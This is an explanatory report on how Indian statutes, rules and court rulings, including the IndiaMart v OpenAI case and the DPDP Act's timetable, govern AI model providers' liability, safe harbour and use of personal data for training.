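# How India's digital laws constrain deployed AI assistants

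## Which Indian laws apply to AI assistants, and which are in force?

An AI assistant is a product that answers people or acts for them in conversation. It is built on a generative model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text, images or sound to produce more of the same. Well-known assistants include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and India is one of their biggest markets. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Times of India* in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in the country. This is OpenAI's own count for one product, so the number of Indians who use any AI assistant is probably larger.

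India has no statute on artificial intelligence in force. AI assistants there fall under laws that Parliament and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote mostly for websites that carry other people's posts, companies that hold personal data, and online games played for money. The only binding text written specifically for generative AI is a February 2026 amendment on realistic synthetic images, video and sound. Some of these laws already bind the provider, meaning the company that offers an assistant to users, whether or not it built the model. The most demanding data protection duties do not start until May 2027.

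### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

Below the Constitution, Acts of Parliament rank highest. An Act can create a new duty, penalty or immunity. Most Acts leave the details to a ministry, which sets them out in rules. These rules are as binding as the Act if they stay within its scope. An advisory ranks lower. It is a letter or notice in which MeitY tells companies what it expects without following the procedure for making rules, so its legal force depends on whether an Act or rule already supports the demand. Companies face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary guideline.

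A rule may not go beyond its parent Act because a ministry can make law only with the power Parliament gives it, and on the terms Parliament sets. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act), which Parliament passed in August of that year, sets fairly typical terms. Section 40 lets the government make rules "not inconsistent with the provisions of this Act", and only after it has published a draft. Under section 41, the government must then lay the rules before both Houses for thirty days, and the Houses can agree to change or annul them.

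The Act limits what MeitY can do by rule, as its fines show. The highest penalty is 250 crore rupees (a crore is ten million, so 2.5 billion rupees). Section 42 lets the government raise that figure by notification, but to no more than double the original. If MeitY wrote a rule that tripled the fine, a court could set it aside because the Act would not authorise it. The same limit matters for assistants because MeitY can decide by rule what an online service must do to keep an immunity that an Act gives it, but cannot use a rule to cover a company that the Act leaves out.

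The procedure takes time, which is part of the appeal of advisories. MeitY published its draft data protection rules on 3 January 2025 and allowed forty-five days for objections. It received 6,915 comments, according to the government explainer *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), and did not issue the final rules until November.

### The laws themselves

The oldest of these laws is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main statute on online services. Section 79 gives intermediaries that meet certain conditions safe harbour, which is immunity from liability for third-party content. Under the Act, an intermediary is a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others, as distinct from an originator, who sends or generates a message. A social network easily qualifies as an intermediary, but people dispute whether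 a company whose software composes answers does too.

The conditions for safe harbour include due diligence, which MeitY spelled out in the Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules). The law firm Freshfields, in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), describes the rules as a framework for social media platforms and online content providers, including digital news publishers. MeitY has amended them four times, in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026 (Vikaspedia, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, 2026). The 2025 amendment added safeguards to the removal of unlawful content. The 2026 amendment introduced the term synthetically generated information (SGI), which covers audio or visual content that is made or altered by computer, appears real and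 depicts a person or event as if genuine, but does not cover text on its own.

The DPDP Act has a different purpose. Its opening words recognise both people's right to protect their personal data and the need to process that data for lawful purposes. It applies to companies abroad if they process data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, which includes every American provider with Indian users. The 23 rules in MeitY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) supply the details, such as what a consent notice must contain and how to verify that someone is a child's parent.

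The third statute is the Parliament of India's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (2025). It prohibits online money games, which people play for stakes in the hope of winning money, including those run from outside India. The ban covers games of skill and chance, as well as advertising and payments for them, according to the public broadcaster News On AIR's *Promotion & Regulation of Online Gaming Rules, 2026 comes into force* (2026). A user can ask an assistant to recommend or pay for such a game.

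MeitY has also issued advisories to AI companies. In March 2024 it told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users, and about two weeks later it replaced that advisory with one that dropped the requirement. Advisories let the ministry react within days to a new product or a scandal, but lawyers disagree about whether they are legally binding.

### One company, several roles

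The data protection law uses its own terms and classifies companies differently from the IT Act. A data fiduciary is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how personal data is processed, roughly like a "controller" in EU law. A data processor handles data on a fiduciary's behalf. The data principal is the person the data is about and, if that person is a child, also includes the parents. The government can also designate a fiduciary as a significant data fiduciary, which has extra duties because of the volume, sensitivity or risk of its processing.

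OpenAI decides what happens to conversations with ChatGPT, so it is a data fiduciary for them. When a bank puts an assistant on its website and rents the underlying model from another company, the bank is the provider and the data fiduciary, and the model company is its processor. If the model company also keeps the customers' messages to improve its own products, it is choosing a purpose for itself, so it also becomes a fiduciary under the Act's definition. Under section 8, the bank, as a fiduciary, is responsible for what its processor does, regardless of their agreement.

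These labels can overlap, so a provider can be a data fiduciary under one statute and an intermediary under another for the same conversation. Under section 38 of the DPDP Act, the Act's duties apply in addition to those in other laws, and the Act prevails only where it conflicts with them.

### What is in force in December 2026

The DPDP Act starts in three stages, which the government set in notification G.S.R. 843(E) (MeitY, *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2025). Sources differ by a day on the dates. Digital India's *Simplified compliance framework for start-ups and certain data fiduciaries*, a MeitY page, dates the notification 13 November 2025, and *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) accordingly puts the last stage at 13 May 2027. The Press Information Bureau dates the notification 14 November.

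The documents are dated the 13th, but the Gazette, the official journal in which Indian laws take effect, published them on the 14th. Sagus Legal's *MeitY Notifies DPDP Rules, Enforcement Timelines and Formation of the Board* records this publication date, and the Gazette reference number of the Rules confirms it. The 14th is the better reading because the periods in G.S.R. 843(E) run from publication, and the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas uses that date in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025). A cautious provider would still aim to be ready a day early.

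| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Date of effect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Act | In force | 2000 | Safe harbour for intermediaries, among much else |
| IT Rules | In force | 2021 | Due diligence for intermediaries |
| IT Rules, amendment of October 2025 | In force | 15 November 2025 | Safeguards for the removal of unlawful content |
| IT Rules, amendment of 10 February 2026 | In force | 20 February 2026 | Synthetic media; shorter time limits |
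| DPDP Act and Rules, stage one | In force | 14 November 2025 | Definitions, Data Protection Board, power to make rules |
| DPDP Act and Rules, stage two | In force | 14 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| DPDP Act and Rules, stage three | Notified, not yet in force | 14 May 2027 | Notice, consent, security, children, users' rights, penalties |
| DPDP Removal of Difficulties Order, 2026 | Issued; the duties it clarifies are not yet in force | 14 May 2027 for those duties | Consent for children and people with disabilities; data audits |
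| Online Gaming Act and Rules | In force | 1 May 2026 | Ban on online money games; a new regulator |
| MeitY advisories on AI | Issued; legal force disputed | Various | The ministry's expectations of companies |
| A statute on AI | Proposed only | None | None yet |

The Gazette text of MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) gives the date for the synthetic media rules, and a MeitY notice, Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), gives the date for the 2025 amendment. The government published the gaming law's commencement notifications on 22 April 2026, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Statutory Update New Legal Framework for Online Gaming from 1st May 2026* (2026). A second government explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *A New Era of Online Gaming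 Governance* (2026), gives the same starting date for the Rules. The Removal of Difficulties Order, which India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covered in October, is based on section 43 of the DPDP Act, which lets the government fix problems by order during the Act's first three years.

Very little changed for users of AI assistants on the day the government notified the Rules, though its explainer of November 2025 called the notification the "full operationalisation" of the DPDP Act. Stage one created the Data Protection Board, which will inquire into breaches and impose penalties, and gave the government its power to make rules. Stage two lets companies apply to become consent managers, registered go-betweens through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. All of a provider's duties to its users take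 effect in stage three.

Until stage three begins, Section 43A of the IT Act remains in force. It makes a company pay compensation if its negligence with sensitive personal data causes someone a loss. This protection is much more limited than the one that will replace it.

### One exchange, step by step

The first legal question about an AI assistant arises before anyone uses it, when the provider trains the model on text that includes personal data about Indians. The DPDP Act will govern this kind of processing from May 2027, but it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, such as a blogger's account of her own views.

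Suppose a student tells an AI assistant that she is failing chemistry and sleeping badly, and names her school. This is personal data, and under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, even collecting or storing it counts as processing. From May 2027, the provider will need her consent to process it, unless the processing falls under one of a short list of "legitimate uses". If the provider asks for consent, it must give her a notice explaining what data it wants and why, which she can choose to read in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

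The Act treats everyone under eighteen as a child, so the provider will first need verifiable parental consent for her, meaning consent from a parent whose identity and adulthood it has checked. A provider that fails in its duties towards children can be penalised up to 200 crore rupees. These provisions also take effect only in stage three.

The IT Rules already apply to the assistant's written reply if the company counts as an intermediary, and they cover unlawful content in general. If the user had asked where to play rummy for cash, the gaming law, which has been in force since May 2026, would also have applied.

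Next she asks for a lifelike picture of her chemistry teacher dancing at a wedding. A realistic image of a real person at an event that never took place is synthetically generated information (SGI). Since 20 February 2026, the IT Rules have required intermediaries whose tools make such images to block the unlawful ones and label the rest.

The picture spreads through the school, and the teacher complains. Because his complaint is about content, he can take it to the provider under the IT Rules, which now allow seven days for most grievances and much less for some intimate or impersonating material. The girl may also have a complaint under the DPDP Act about what the provider did with her messages. From May 2027, she can take it to the provider, which will have up to ninety days to respond, then to the Data Protection Board, and on appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal.

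The Data Protection Board has existed in law since November 2025, and MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. A ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026) that the government had still not settled the appointments by 14 November, when prospective consent managers could begin applying to the Board for registration.

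## Is an AI assistant an intermediary with safe harbour?

The student can't bring her complaint about her own messages until the data protection law takes effect, but a complaint about what an assistant wrote can go to court now under existing statutes. The second complaint's chances of success depend partly on whether the provider counts as an intermediary under the IT Act, because only intermediaries can claim safe harbour.

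The provider of an AI assistant probably does not count as an intermediary with safe harbour for text that the model composes. The Calcutta High Court took that view of ChatGPT in May 2026, but only provisionally, and the parties had settled by November. The provider has a much better claim to safe harbour for the files, links and posts that the assistant stores or passes on for other people.

### Intermediaries and originators

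Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary as anyone who stores or transmits records on behalf of others, or provides any service with respect to those records. Its listed examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes, but not software that generates text.

The definition applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for some records and not others. A newspaper's website is an intermediary for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. The same could be true of an AI assistant's provider. When a user uploads a contract and asks for a summary, the provider stores the contract on the user's behalf, which fits the definition well. The summary, however, is a new record written by the provider's software.

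Under section 2(1)(za), a person can be an originator by causing a message to be sent or generated, without doing so personally. The definition excludes intermediaries, so a court has to decide whether a company is an intermediary before calling it an originator. The Act uses the term mainly to determine who sent an electronic message and when. Section 11 attributes a message to the originator if it came from an information system that the originator programmed, or had someone program, to run automatically. That wording fits ChatGPT fairly well, although Parliament adopted it in 2000, when such a system might have sent order confirmations.

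### The conditions of section 79

Section 79, in its present form since 2009, protects an intermediary only from liability for third-party information, data and links. To qualify for this protection, an intermediary must meet one of two conditions: either it only provides access to a system that carries other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, choose its recipients, or "select or modify" its contents. It must also follow the IT Rules.

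In a typical chat the user starts the exchange and receives the reply, so an assistant's difficulty is with the condition that an intermediary not "select or modify" the information. Two Delhi High Court rulings give providers some support. In *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), the court protected a site that changed the format of users' videos, because software did this automatically and left the content alone. In *Amazon v Amway* (2020), it rejected the idea that the Act protects only "passive" intermediaries. A model also works automatically, but it changes the content. An assistant that reads five web pages and writes one paragraph from them has extensively selected and modified the information.

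Section 79(3) also withdraws protection from an intermediary that conspires in or aids an unlawful act, or that fails to remove unlawful material quickly after receiving "actual knowledge" of it or a notice from the government.

In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed "actual knowledge" to knowledge of a court order. It reasoned that if any complaint counted, companies like Google and Facebook would have to judge millions of demands and would be at risk whenever they refused one. The Court also confined both court orders and government notices to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows limits on speech, which include defamation. A person defamed by a post can still complain to the platform, and the IT Rules require the platform to deal with the complaint, but it keeps its immunity if it considers the complaint and disagrees.

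Losing safe harbour does not by itself make a company liable. Section 79 is a defence, so without it the claimant still has to prove that the company broke another law, such as those on defamation, copyright or obscenity. A website that broke every due diligence rule but published only recipes would lose its immunity, probably with no practical effect. News reports tend to blur the distinction between losing immunity and being liable. Outlook India, covering a minister's statement to Parliament in July 2026, wrote that firms which ignore the IT Rules "will face prosecution under existing laws". A fuller news agency report, ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), describes them as liable for "consequential action under applicable laws", which is more accurate.

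### IndiaMart v OpenAI

In December 2025 IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in the Calcutta High Court, alleging that OpenAI deliberately kept IndiaMart links out of ChatGPT's answers. The law firm JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) sets out the facts. Even users who asked for products from IndiaMart got links to the sellers' own websites, while ChatGPT still linked to DHGate, Pinduoduo, Shopee and Taobao. OpenAI said it was withholding the links because the US Trade Representative had put IndiaMart on its 2024 list of "notorious markets", which that office associates with intellectual property violations. IndiaMart answered that the list was not legally binding and that the four rival marketplaces were on it too.

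IndiaMart alleged infringement of its intellectual property, disparagement, unfair trade practice and violations of the IT Act. The IT Act claim depended on OpenAI being an intermediary. IndiaMart argued that ChatGPT works like a search engine, which the Act lists as an intermediary, and that the IT Rules therefore applied. Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that IndiaMart read Rule 3(1)(n), which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights, as a ban on discrimination. Companies usually seek intermediary status for its immunity, but IndiaMart wanted OpenAI classed as an intermediary so that it would be bound by these duties.

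In December 2025, on a first look at the evidence, the court saw a strong case of selective discrimination against IndiaMart, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *IndiaMART Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Discriminatory Exclusion from ChatGPT Results* (2025). But on 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order ChatGPT to show IndiaMart's links while the suit was pending.

Justice Kapur's main reason was that IndiaMart had no right to the links. No contract, statute or constitutional provision obliged OpenAI to promote another company's business, and IndiaMart had lost only web traffic and perhaps profit, which the law does not normally protect on their own. The intellectual property claims also failed. Referring to IndiaMart by name did not dilute its trademark, and its pleadings gave no details of any copied work. A disparagement claim needs a published statement, but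 IndiaMart was complaining about an omission. Justice Kapur treated the use of the American list as an internal business decision that a court could not review. He also noted that an order would need continuous supervision, and that IndiaMart had earlier blocked ChatGPT from crawling its website.

He did not strictly need to classify ChatGPT for this, since a company with no right to a link has none against an intermediary either, unless rule 3(1)(n) creates one, but he classified it anyway. He reasoned that a search engine works like a directory, crawling the web and showing the user which sites may hold the answer, while a large language model, the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, uses large volumes of data and what it has learned to produce new content in reply. He therefore found ChatGPT prima facie to be an originator, and called it "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary".

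The judge left the final decision for trial, after technical and expert evidence. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* quotes him as calling the question "complicated and vexed". Several headlines are firmer than the judgment. Prime Legal, for instance, says the court held that platforms like ChatGPT "cannot claim" to be passive intermediaries, though it mentions the need for a trial further down. JSA calls the ruling an early judicial signal, which is a fairer description than the title of its own piece.

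Justice Kapur also pointed out that the IT Act predates modern AI systems and called for legislation, "not only" government advisories. In his view, the new law should create a distinct liability for AI platforms and divide it between developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation over the system".

The trial will probably never happen. IndiaMart appealed, but on 17 November 2026 its lawyer told the appeal bench that the parties had settled, and the bench dismissed the appeal as "not pressed". Basak's *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors* (2026), the order dismissing it, is a few lines long and does not mention the originator question or the suit. Companies seldom keep litigating after they settle, so the expert evidence will most likely have to come from another case. Until then Justice Kapur's view stands, neither confirmed nor overturned. Other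 High Courts are free to disagree with it, though lawyers suing a provider will cite it.

### Is the user the real originator?

The main argument against Justice Kapur's view is that an assistant writes nothing until somebody asks it to. Mohapatra describes the reasoning in *Generative AI*, an article for the legal news site Bar and Bench. On this reasoning, the software is only a resource because it cannot produce content on its own, so the provider who supplies it is an intermediary and the user who writes the prompt is the originator. By Mohapatra's account, the court itself accepted that ChatGPT needs a prompt to produce anything. Prime Legal mentions critics of the ruling who add that the prompt supplies the intent.

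The view that the user is the originator of an AI assistant's output has some support in the Information Technology Act, because an originator includes a person who "causes" a message to be generated. It also matches how people think about older tools. If someone types a libel in a word processor, people don't blame the company that made the software.

But the definition concerns messages to "any other person", and a user who asks a question receives the answer herself. She becomes the originator of those words in the ordinary sense if she then posts them or sends them to a friend. The provider generates a message and delivers it to someone else every time its assistant replies. Also, if typing a prompt made the user responsible for the reply, typing a politician's name into a search engine would make her responsible for the pages that come up, and no one thinks it does.

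Prompts vary greatly in how much of an assistant's output they account for. A user who asks for a news story in which her neighbour takes bribes has supplied the accusation herself. If she only asks what her neighbour does for a living and the assistant answers that he takes bribes, the accusation comes from the assistant. Treating these cases alike would be strange, but the IT Act gives a court only two labels to choose from. Justice Kapur's proposal to divide liability by control would handle the difference better than either label.

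### What the minister's test means for four kinds of assistant

The government has declined to say whether AI assistants in general are intermediaries. Manish Tewari, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether generative AI systems such as chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from those that create their own. On 29 July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, replied in writing that the Act is technology-neutral. ANI quotes him as saying that whether a system is an intermediary depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. He promised no guidelines, and said that any new measures would go through established legislative procedures.

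The minister's reply does not bind a court, and in it he said little more than that a service is an intermediary if it is one under the Act. The reply does rule out the views that all AI assistants have the same status and that a product loses intermediary status merely by containing a model. The four common designs below differ in what they do. The minister did not discuss them, so this section applies his test and the wording of section 79 to each.

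An assistant that answers only from its model has the weakest claim to safe harbour, because Section 79 covers third-party information and the assistant's replies are difficult to attribute to a third party. Training turns the model's sources into billions of numerical settings, and the model normally composes a reply from these without retrieving any particular document. It may occasionally reproduce a passage word for word, but most of its sentences have no other author whom the provider could name.

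An assistant that searches the web and quotes what it finds mixes third-party information with its own. Section 79 expressly protects links, and an accurate quotation under a link is still the website's information, much like the snippet under a search result. The sentences the assistant writes around the quotation are its own. If a page reports that police questioned a man and the assistant writes that they charged him, the provider is responsible for the error. Courts have already separated a single company's functions in this way. In *Google v DRS Logistics* (2023), which Justice Kapur cited on a different point, the Delhi High Court treated Google as an active participant in its advertising business and held that it could not rely on safe harbour for advertisements that turned out to infringe a trademark.

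A social network with a built-in assistant, as X has with Grok, has at least two roles. It is an intermediary for what its users post. But when the assistant replies publicly under a user's post, the words come from the company's own software, and appearing in the same feed does not make them third-party content. If a user then copies the reply into a new post, she is the originator of that post and the network is an intermediary for it. MeitY has so far stressed the platform role, addressing X as an intermediary in its notices about images made with Grok.

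The removal procedure works fairly well for posts. Karnataka politician C.T. Ravi sued over allegedly AI-made images, videos and memes. A Bengaluru civil court ordered Meta to remove the posts from Facebook and Instagram, his lawyer said in ProKerala's *Bengaluru court orders Meta to remove posts in AI-driven defamation case* (2026). Meta could delete the posts because they were on its servers, regardless of whose model had made the pictures.

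A platform that hosts another company's model can have the best claim of the four to safe harbour. If a messaging app carries another firm's bot, the app transmits the bot's messages on that firm's behalf, just as it transmits a human user's. A website where developers upload models for others to download is storing somebody else's files. The claim weakens as the platform takes more control. A bank that offers a rented model under its own name could not easily argue that the answers are a third party's information. The model company might also argue that it was only processing on the bank's behalf, in which case each could say the other was responsible.

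### A false answer about a dentist

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether Dr Rao, a dentist in Pune, is any good. The assistant replies that a court convicted Dr Rao of insurance fraud in 2021, but there was no such case. The patient cancels her appointment and tells Dr Rao why.

If the provider is an intermediary, Dr Rao can complain to its grievance officer, but after *Shreya Singhal* the provider can reject the complaint without losing its immunity. She can hold it liable for the answer only if she gets a court order, or persuades the government to send a notice, and the provider fails to act on it.

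What the provider would remove is unclear. Section 79(3) was written for material stored on a server, but the reply to the patient exists only in the patient's chat history. The next person who asks may get the same accusation in different words, or no accusation at all. To comply in any useful way, the provider would have to stop its assistant from repeating the claim, perhaps by filtering answers that mention the dentist. This may also block true statements about other dentists called Rao.

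Even if the provider is an intermediary, it might fail at an earlier step. Safe harbour protects it only for third-party information, so it would have to show that the false claim of a conviction came from a third party. A website would qualify if the assistant had copied the claim from it. If the model made the claim up, the only other person involved is the patient, whose neutral question about a dentist did not contain it.

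If the provider is an originator, section 79 does not protect it and Dr Rao can sue over the answer straight away. She still has to prove that the words would damage her reputation, that they referred to her, and that someone else read them, as the patient did. She would have no claim if only she had seen the answer. In a civil case she does not generally have to prove that the provider meant to harm her. Criminal defamation, now in section 356 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, requires that the accused intended the words to do harm, or knew or had reason to believe that they would, so a prosecution over a single unforeseen answer would be hard to win.

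Her letter of complaint, which would start a grievance procedure against an intermediary, also carries more weight against an originator because it is evidence that the provider knew the claim was false. That makes every later repetition harder to defend. The damages for one lost appointment would be small. They could grow if the assistant had made the same claim to hundreds of people, but only the provider's records could show that.

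The news agency ANI makes a similar complaint in its Delhi High Court suit against OpenAI. The suit is mainly about copyright, but it also alleges that ChatGPT gives false information and names ANI as the source, according to the law firm CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. In its first substantive ruling, on 24 July 2026, the court refused ANI a temporary injunction. The European Commission's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the ruling as a decision on copyright, so it does little to settle who is responsible for an assistant's mistakes. ANI has appealed (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026), and OpenAI is contesting a different part of the ruling, on training outside India (Business Standard, *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad*,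 2026). The main suit continues, and the allegation about false attribution could still lead a court to consider responsibility for what an assistant says.

### The duties an originator may escape

Most of the IT Rules are addressed to intermediaries, and the main penalty for ignoring them is the loss of safe harbour. This gives a company reason to comply if it has safe harbour and wants to keep it. A provider that is not an intermediary has no safe harbour to lose, and it can argue that the rules do not apply to it.

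In IndiaMart's case, Prime Legal notes, rule 3(1)(n) no longer bound OpenAI once ChatGPT looked like an originator, so IndiaMart lost the one rule that might have given it a right to fair treatment. Dr Rao, similarly, could sue the provider directly but could no longer insist that a grievance officer deal with her complaint within seven days. That may leave her worse off if she only wants a false answer corrected and can't afford a lawyer.

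The problem is larger for synthetic media. When MeitY wrote the February 2026 amendment, it assumed that companies whose tools make realistic images are intermediaries. In its July reply, the government described their duty as preventing users from "creating, generating, modifying or disseminating" unlawful material, and an AI assistant's purpose is to create and generate material. But Justice Kapur called ChatGPT an originator partly because it can make images. If he is right, the amendment may not cover some of the companies MeitY had in mind. Only Parliament could fix this, because a rule cannot widen the Act's definition of an intermediary.

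A provider has little reason to dispute that it is an intermediary. To escape the rules, it would have to argue that its assistant's output is the provider's own, and a claimant like Dr Rao could quote that argument against it in a later case. Following the rules is less burdensome and leaves the provider free to plead section 79 when someone sues. Most large providers will therefore probably behave as if they were intermediaries until someone forces a decision. The companies most likely to claim otherwise are those facing a duty they badly want to avoid, as OpenAI was when IndiaMart demanded its links.

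## What data may a provider train an assistant on?

A provider's status under the IT Act starts to matter when its assistant answers someone. The data protection law applies earlier, to the text the model is trained on. Providers take much of that text from the open web, and a lot of it is about people who have never used an assistant.

From May 2027, when the relevant parts of the DPDP Act take effect, a provider will be able to train without consent on personal data that people published themselves or that Indian law obliged someone to publish. It will also be able to train on its users' conversations if they specifically agree. There is no obvious lawful way to train a commercial model on most other personal data on the web, and a large web dataset will almost certainly contain some of it. The Copyright Act, 1957, which is already in force, separately limits what a provider may train on.

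### The public-data exclusion

Section 3(c)(ii) of the DPDP Act, notified but not yet in force, exempts some personal data from the entire Act. The exemption covers data that the data principal "made or caused to be made publicly available", and data that somebody else published because a law in force in India required them to. The provision's only illustration is a person who puts her own details on social media while blogging her views.

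Where the exclusion for publicly available data applies, the provider needs no consent, and the person has no right under the Act to have the data erased. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, point out that Parliament set no limit on the scale of the processing or on what a company later does with the data. India Briefing notes that nothing in the Act ends the exclusion when a company combines the data with other data or trains a model on it. This is generous to AI companies, and EU law has no such blanket exclusion.

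The Act's exemption for public data depends on how the data became public, so being findable online is not enough. The Act still covers what people post about their neighbours, stolen customer databases, and staff lists that a company exposed by accident. Data published under a legal obligation is exempt only if the obligation comes from Indian law, so an American court filing that names an engineer in Hyderabad does not qualify on that ground. Newspapers usually publish by choice rather than under a legal obligation, and the Act has no exemption for journalism, so it probably also covers much of what a news archive contains about private individuals.

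Tech Law Forum, a law journal at NALSAR University, objects that Parliament did not define the word "caused", leaving it unclear whether a person must intend publication or whether a passive role is enough. Someone who joins a social network and never changes its default setting from "public" has arguably caused her posts to be public without choosing to. The Act also has no rule for deleted posts. A crawler may still have a copy of a post after its author deletes it, and a provider could argue that she did make the data public.

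The government has not made clear which public data is exempt from the DPDP Act. Darugar and Rajkotwala report that in August 2024 the minister of state for electronics and information technology told the upper house of Parliament that scraping publicly available user data remained subject to the Act, including its consent obligations. They think this is hard to reconcile with section 3(c)(ii). The minister's statement is correct for public data that fails that section's test, but wrong if he meant all public data. MeitY could have drawn the line more clearly in the DPDP Rules, but they do not define "publicly available".

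### Three scraped records

Suppose a crawler collects three pages that mention Meera, a schoolteacher in Nagpur.

If a woman posts publicly about living with diabetes, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act does not cover the post because she published the information herself. This is true even though health is a sensitive subject. But if she adds that her mother also has diabetes, that sentence is about her mother, who did not publish it. The provider would need a lawful ground to train on that sentence.

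A friend's post includes a photograph of Meera in a hospital bed. The Act probably does not cover the friend, because it exempts individuals who process personal data for a personal or domestic purpose. The provider has no such purpose. It could rely on the exclusion for data that a person has made public only if Meera asked her friend to tell everyone, because she may then have caused the publication. The provider could not tell from the page whether she did.

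The last record is a court order in Meera's dispute with her landlord. Darugar and Rajkotwala list court records among the materials that fall outside the Act. India Briefing includes them only where a law requires their publication, which is closer to the wording of section 3(c)(ii). If the court had to publish the order, the provider can use the information about Meera in it. If the court was free to publish it but not required to, or if a lawyer put a confidential filing online, the provider cannot rely on this part of the exemption. If a legal website adds facts about Meera from an interview with the landlord, the court's duty to publish does not cover those facts.

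A person could sort these three records in a few minutes by ringing Meera, but a crawler has only the text and the web address. To apply section 3(c)(ii) properly, the provider would have to know who wrote each page, whom each sentence is about and why it went online, for billions of pages. The experts in Storyboard18's *India’s DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal* (2025) call the test extremely difficult to apply to such mixed datasets. A provider could use filters to accept official court websites and drop known leaks, which would help a little, but no filter can determine whether Meera approved of the photograph.

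As Darugar and Rajkotwala argue, if only some of the personal data in a dataset is excluded from the Act, the Act still governs the rest, and the provider needs a lawful ground for using it.

Section 3(b) extends the Act to foreign companies that serve people in India, so it matters little where the training happens. A provider probably couldn't avoid the Act by arguing that it trains one model for the whole world, because the section's phrase "in connection with any activity related to offering" is very broad.

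### Consent and the listed uses

Section 4 allows two grounds for processing personal data covered by the Act, consent and the "certain legitimate uses" listed in section 7. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, describes that list as closed. The Act has no general "legitimate interests" ground, which companies in the EU often rely on when they train models.

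A provider cannot in practice get valid consent for scraped data. Consent must be specific, informed and given by a clear affirmative action, and a notice must come with or before the request. A provider cannot notify everyone mentioned on the web, because it has no address for most of them and often could not tell which of several people with the same name a page is about.

Section 7 lists nine uses, seven of which concern state functions, legal obligations, court orders and emergencies. A government department that trained a model to carry out a statutory function might qualify, but a company selling an assistant would not.

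The eighth ground covers employment. IBA's *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework* suggests that it allows many uses of AI in managing staff. It might also let an employer tune an internal assistant on its own personnel records, but it does not help a company that scrapes strangers' data.

The remaining use, section 7(a), applies when a person voluntarily gives her data to a company for a particular purpose and does not object. Parliament's example is a customer who gives a pharmacy her details and asks it to text her a receipt. Meera gave her friend a photograph, or perhaps just didn't stop him from taking one, but she gave the provider nothing. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva concludes that section 7 has no general exemption for commercial AI training, and the section's wording clearly supports that conclusion.

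The Act will not apply to training that finishes before it takes effect in May 2027. But storing personal data counts as processing, so a provider that keeps its old datasets will need a legal ground for holding them from then on.

### Does commercial training count as research?

The provider's best remaining argument rests on section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing that is "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes". The exemption applies only if nobody uses the personal data to make a decision specific to the person it is about, and the processing meets the government's standards. Like the rest of section 17, it has been notified but is not yet in force.

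The Second Schedule to MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) sets out the standards. A researcher must process the data lawfully, use only what the research needs and keep it only as long as necessary. She must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent, secure it against breaches, and remain accountable for meeting these standards. Rule 16, which applies the standards, omits the Act's condition about decisions, but providers must still meet that condition because a rule cannot loosen its parent Act.

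A provider could reasonably argue that the exemption covers training. Parliament did not define research or confine it to universities. Training a language model is literally a statistical exercise, because the software adjusts numbers until it predicts text better. Training itself also involves no decision about Meera.

Darugar and Rajkotwala think that commercial training usually fails anyway, because companies build these models for products that rank, recommend and profile, and the data therefore influences decisions about individuals. This seems a stretch to me for a general assistant. If a recruiter asks it to compare two CVs, the decision rests mostly on the CVs, and what the model once read about Meera plays no part unless she is a candidate. The objection is much stronger for a model built to score people from what it has learned about them.

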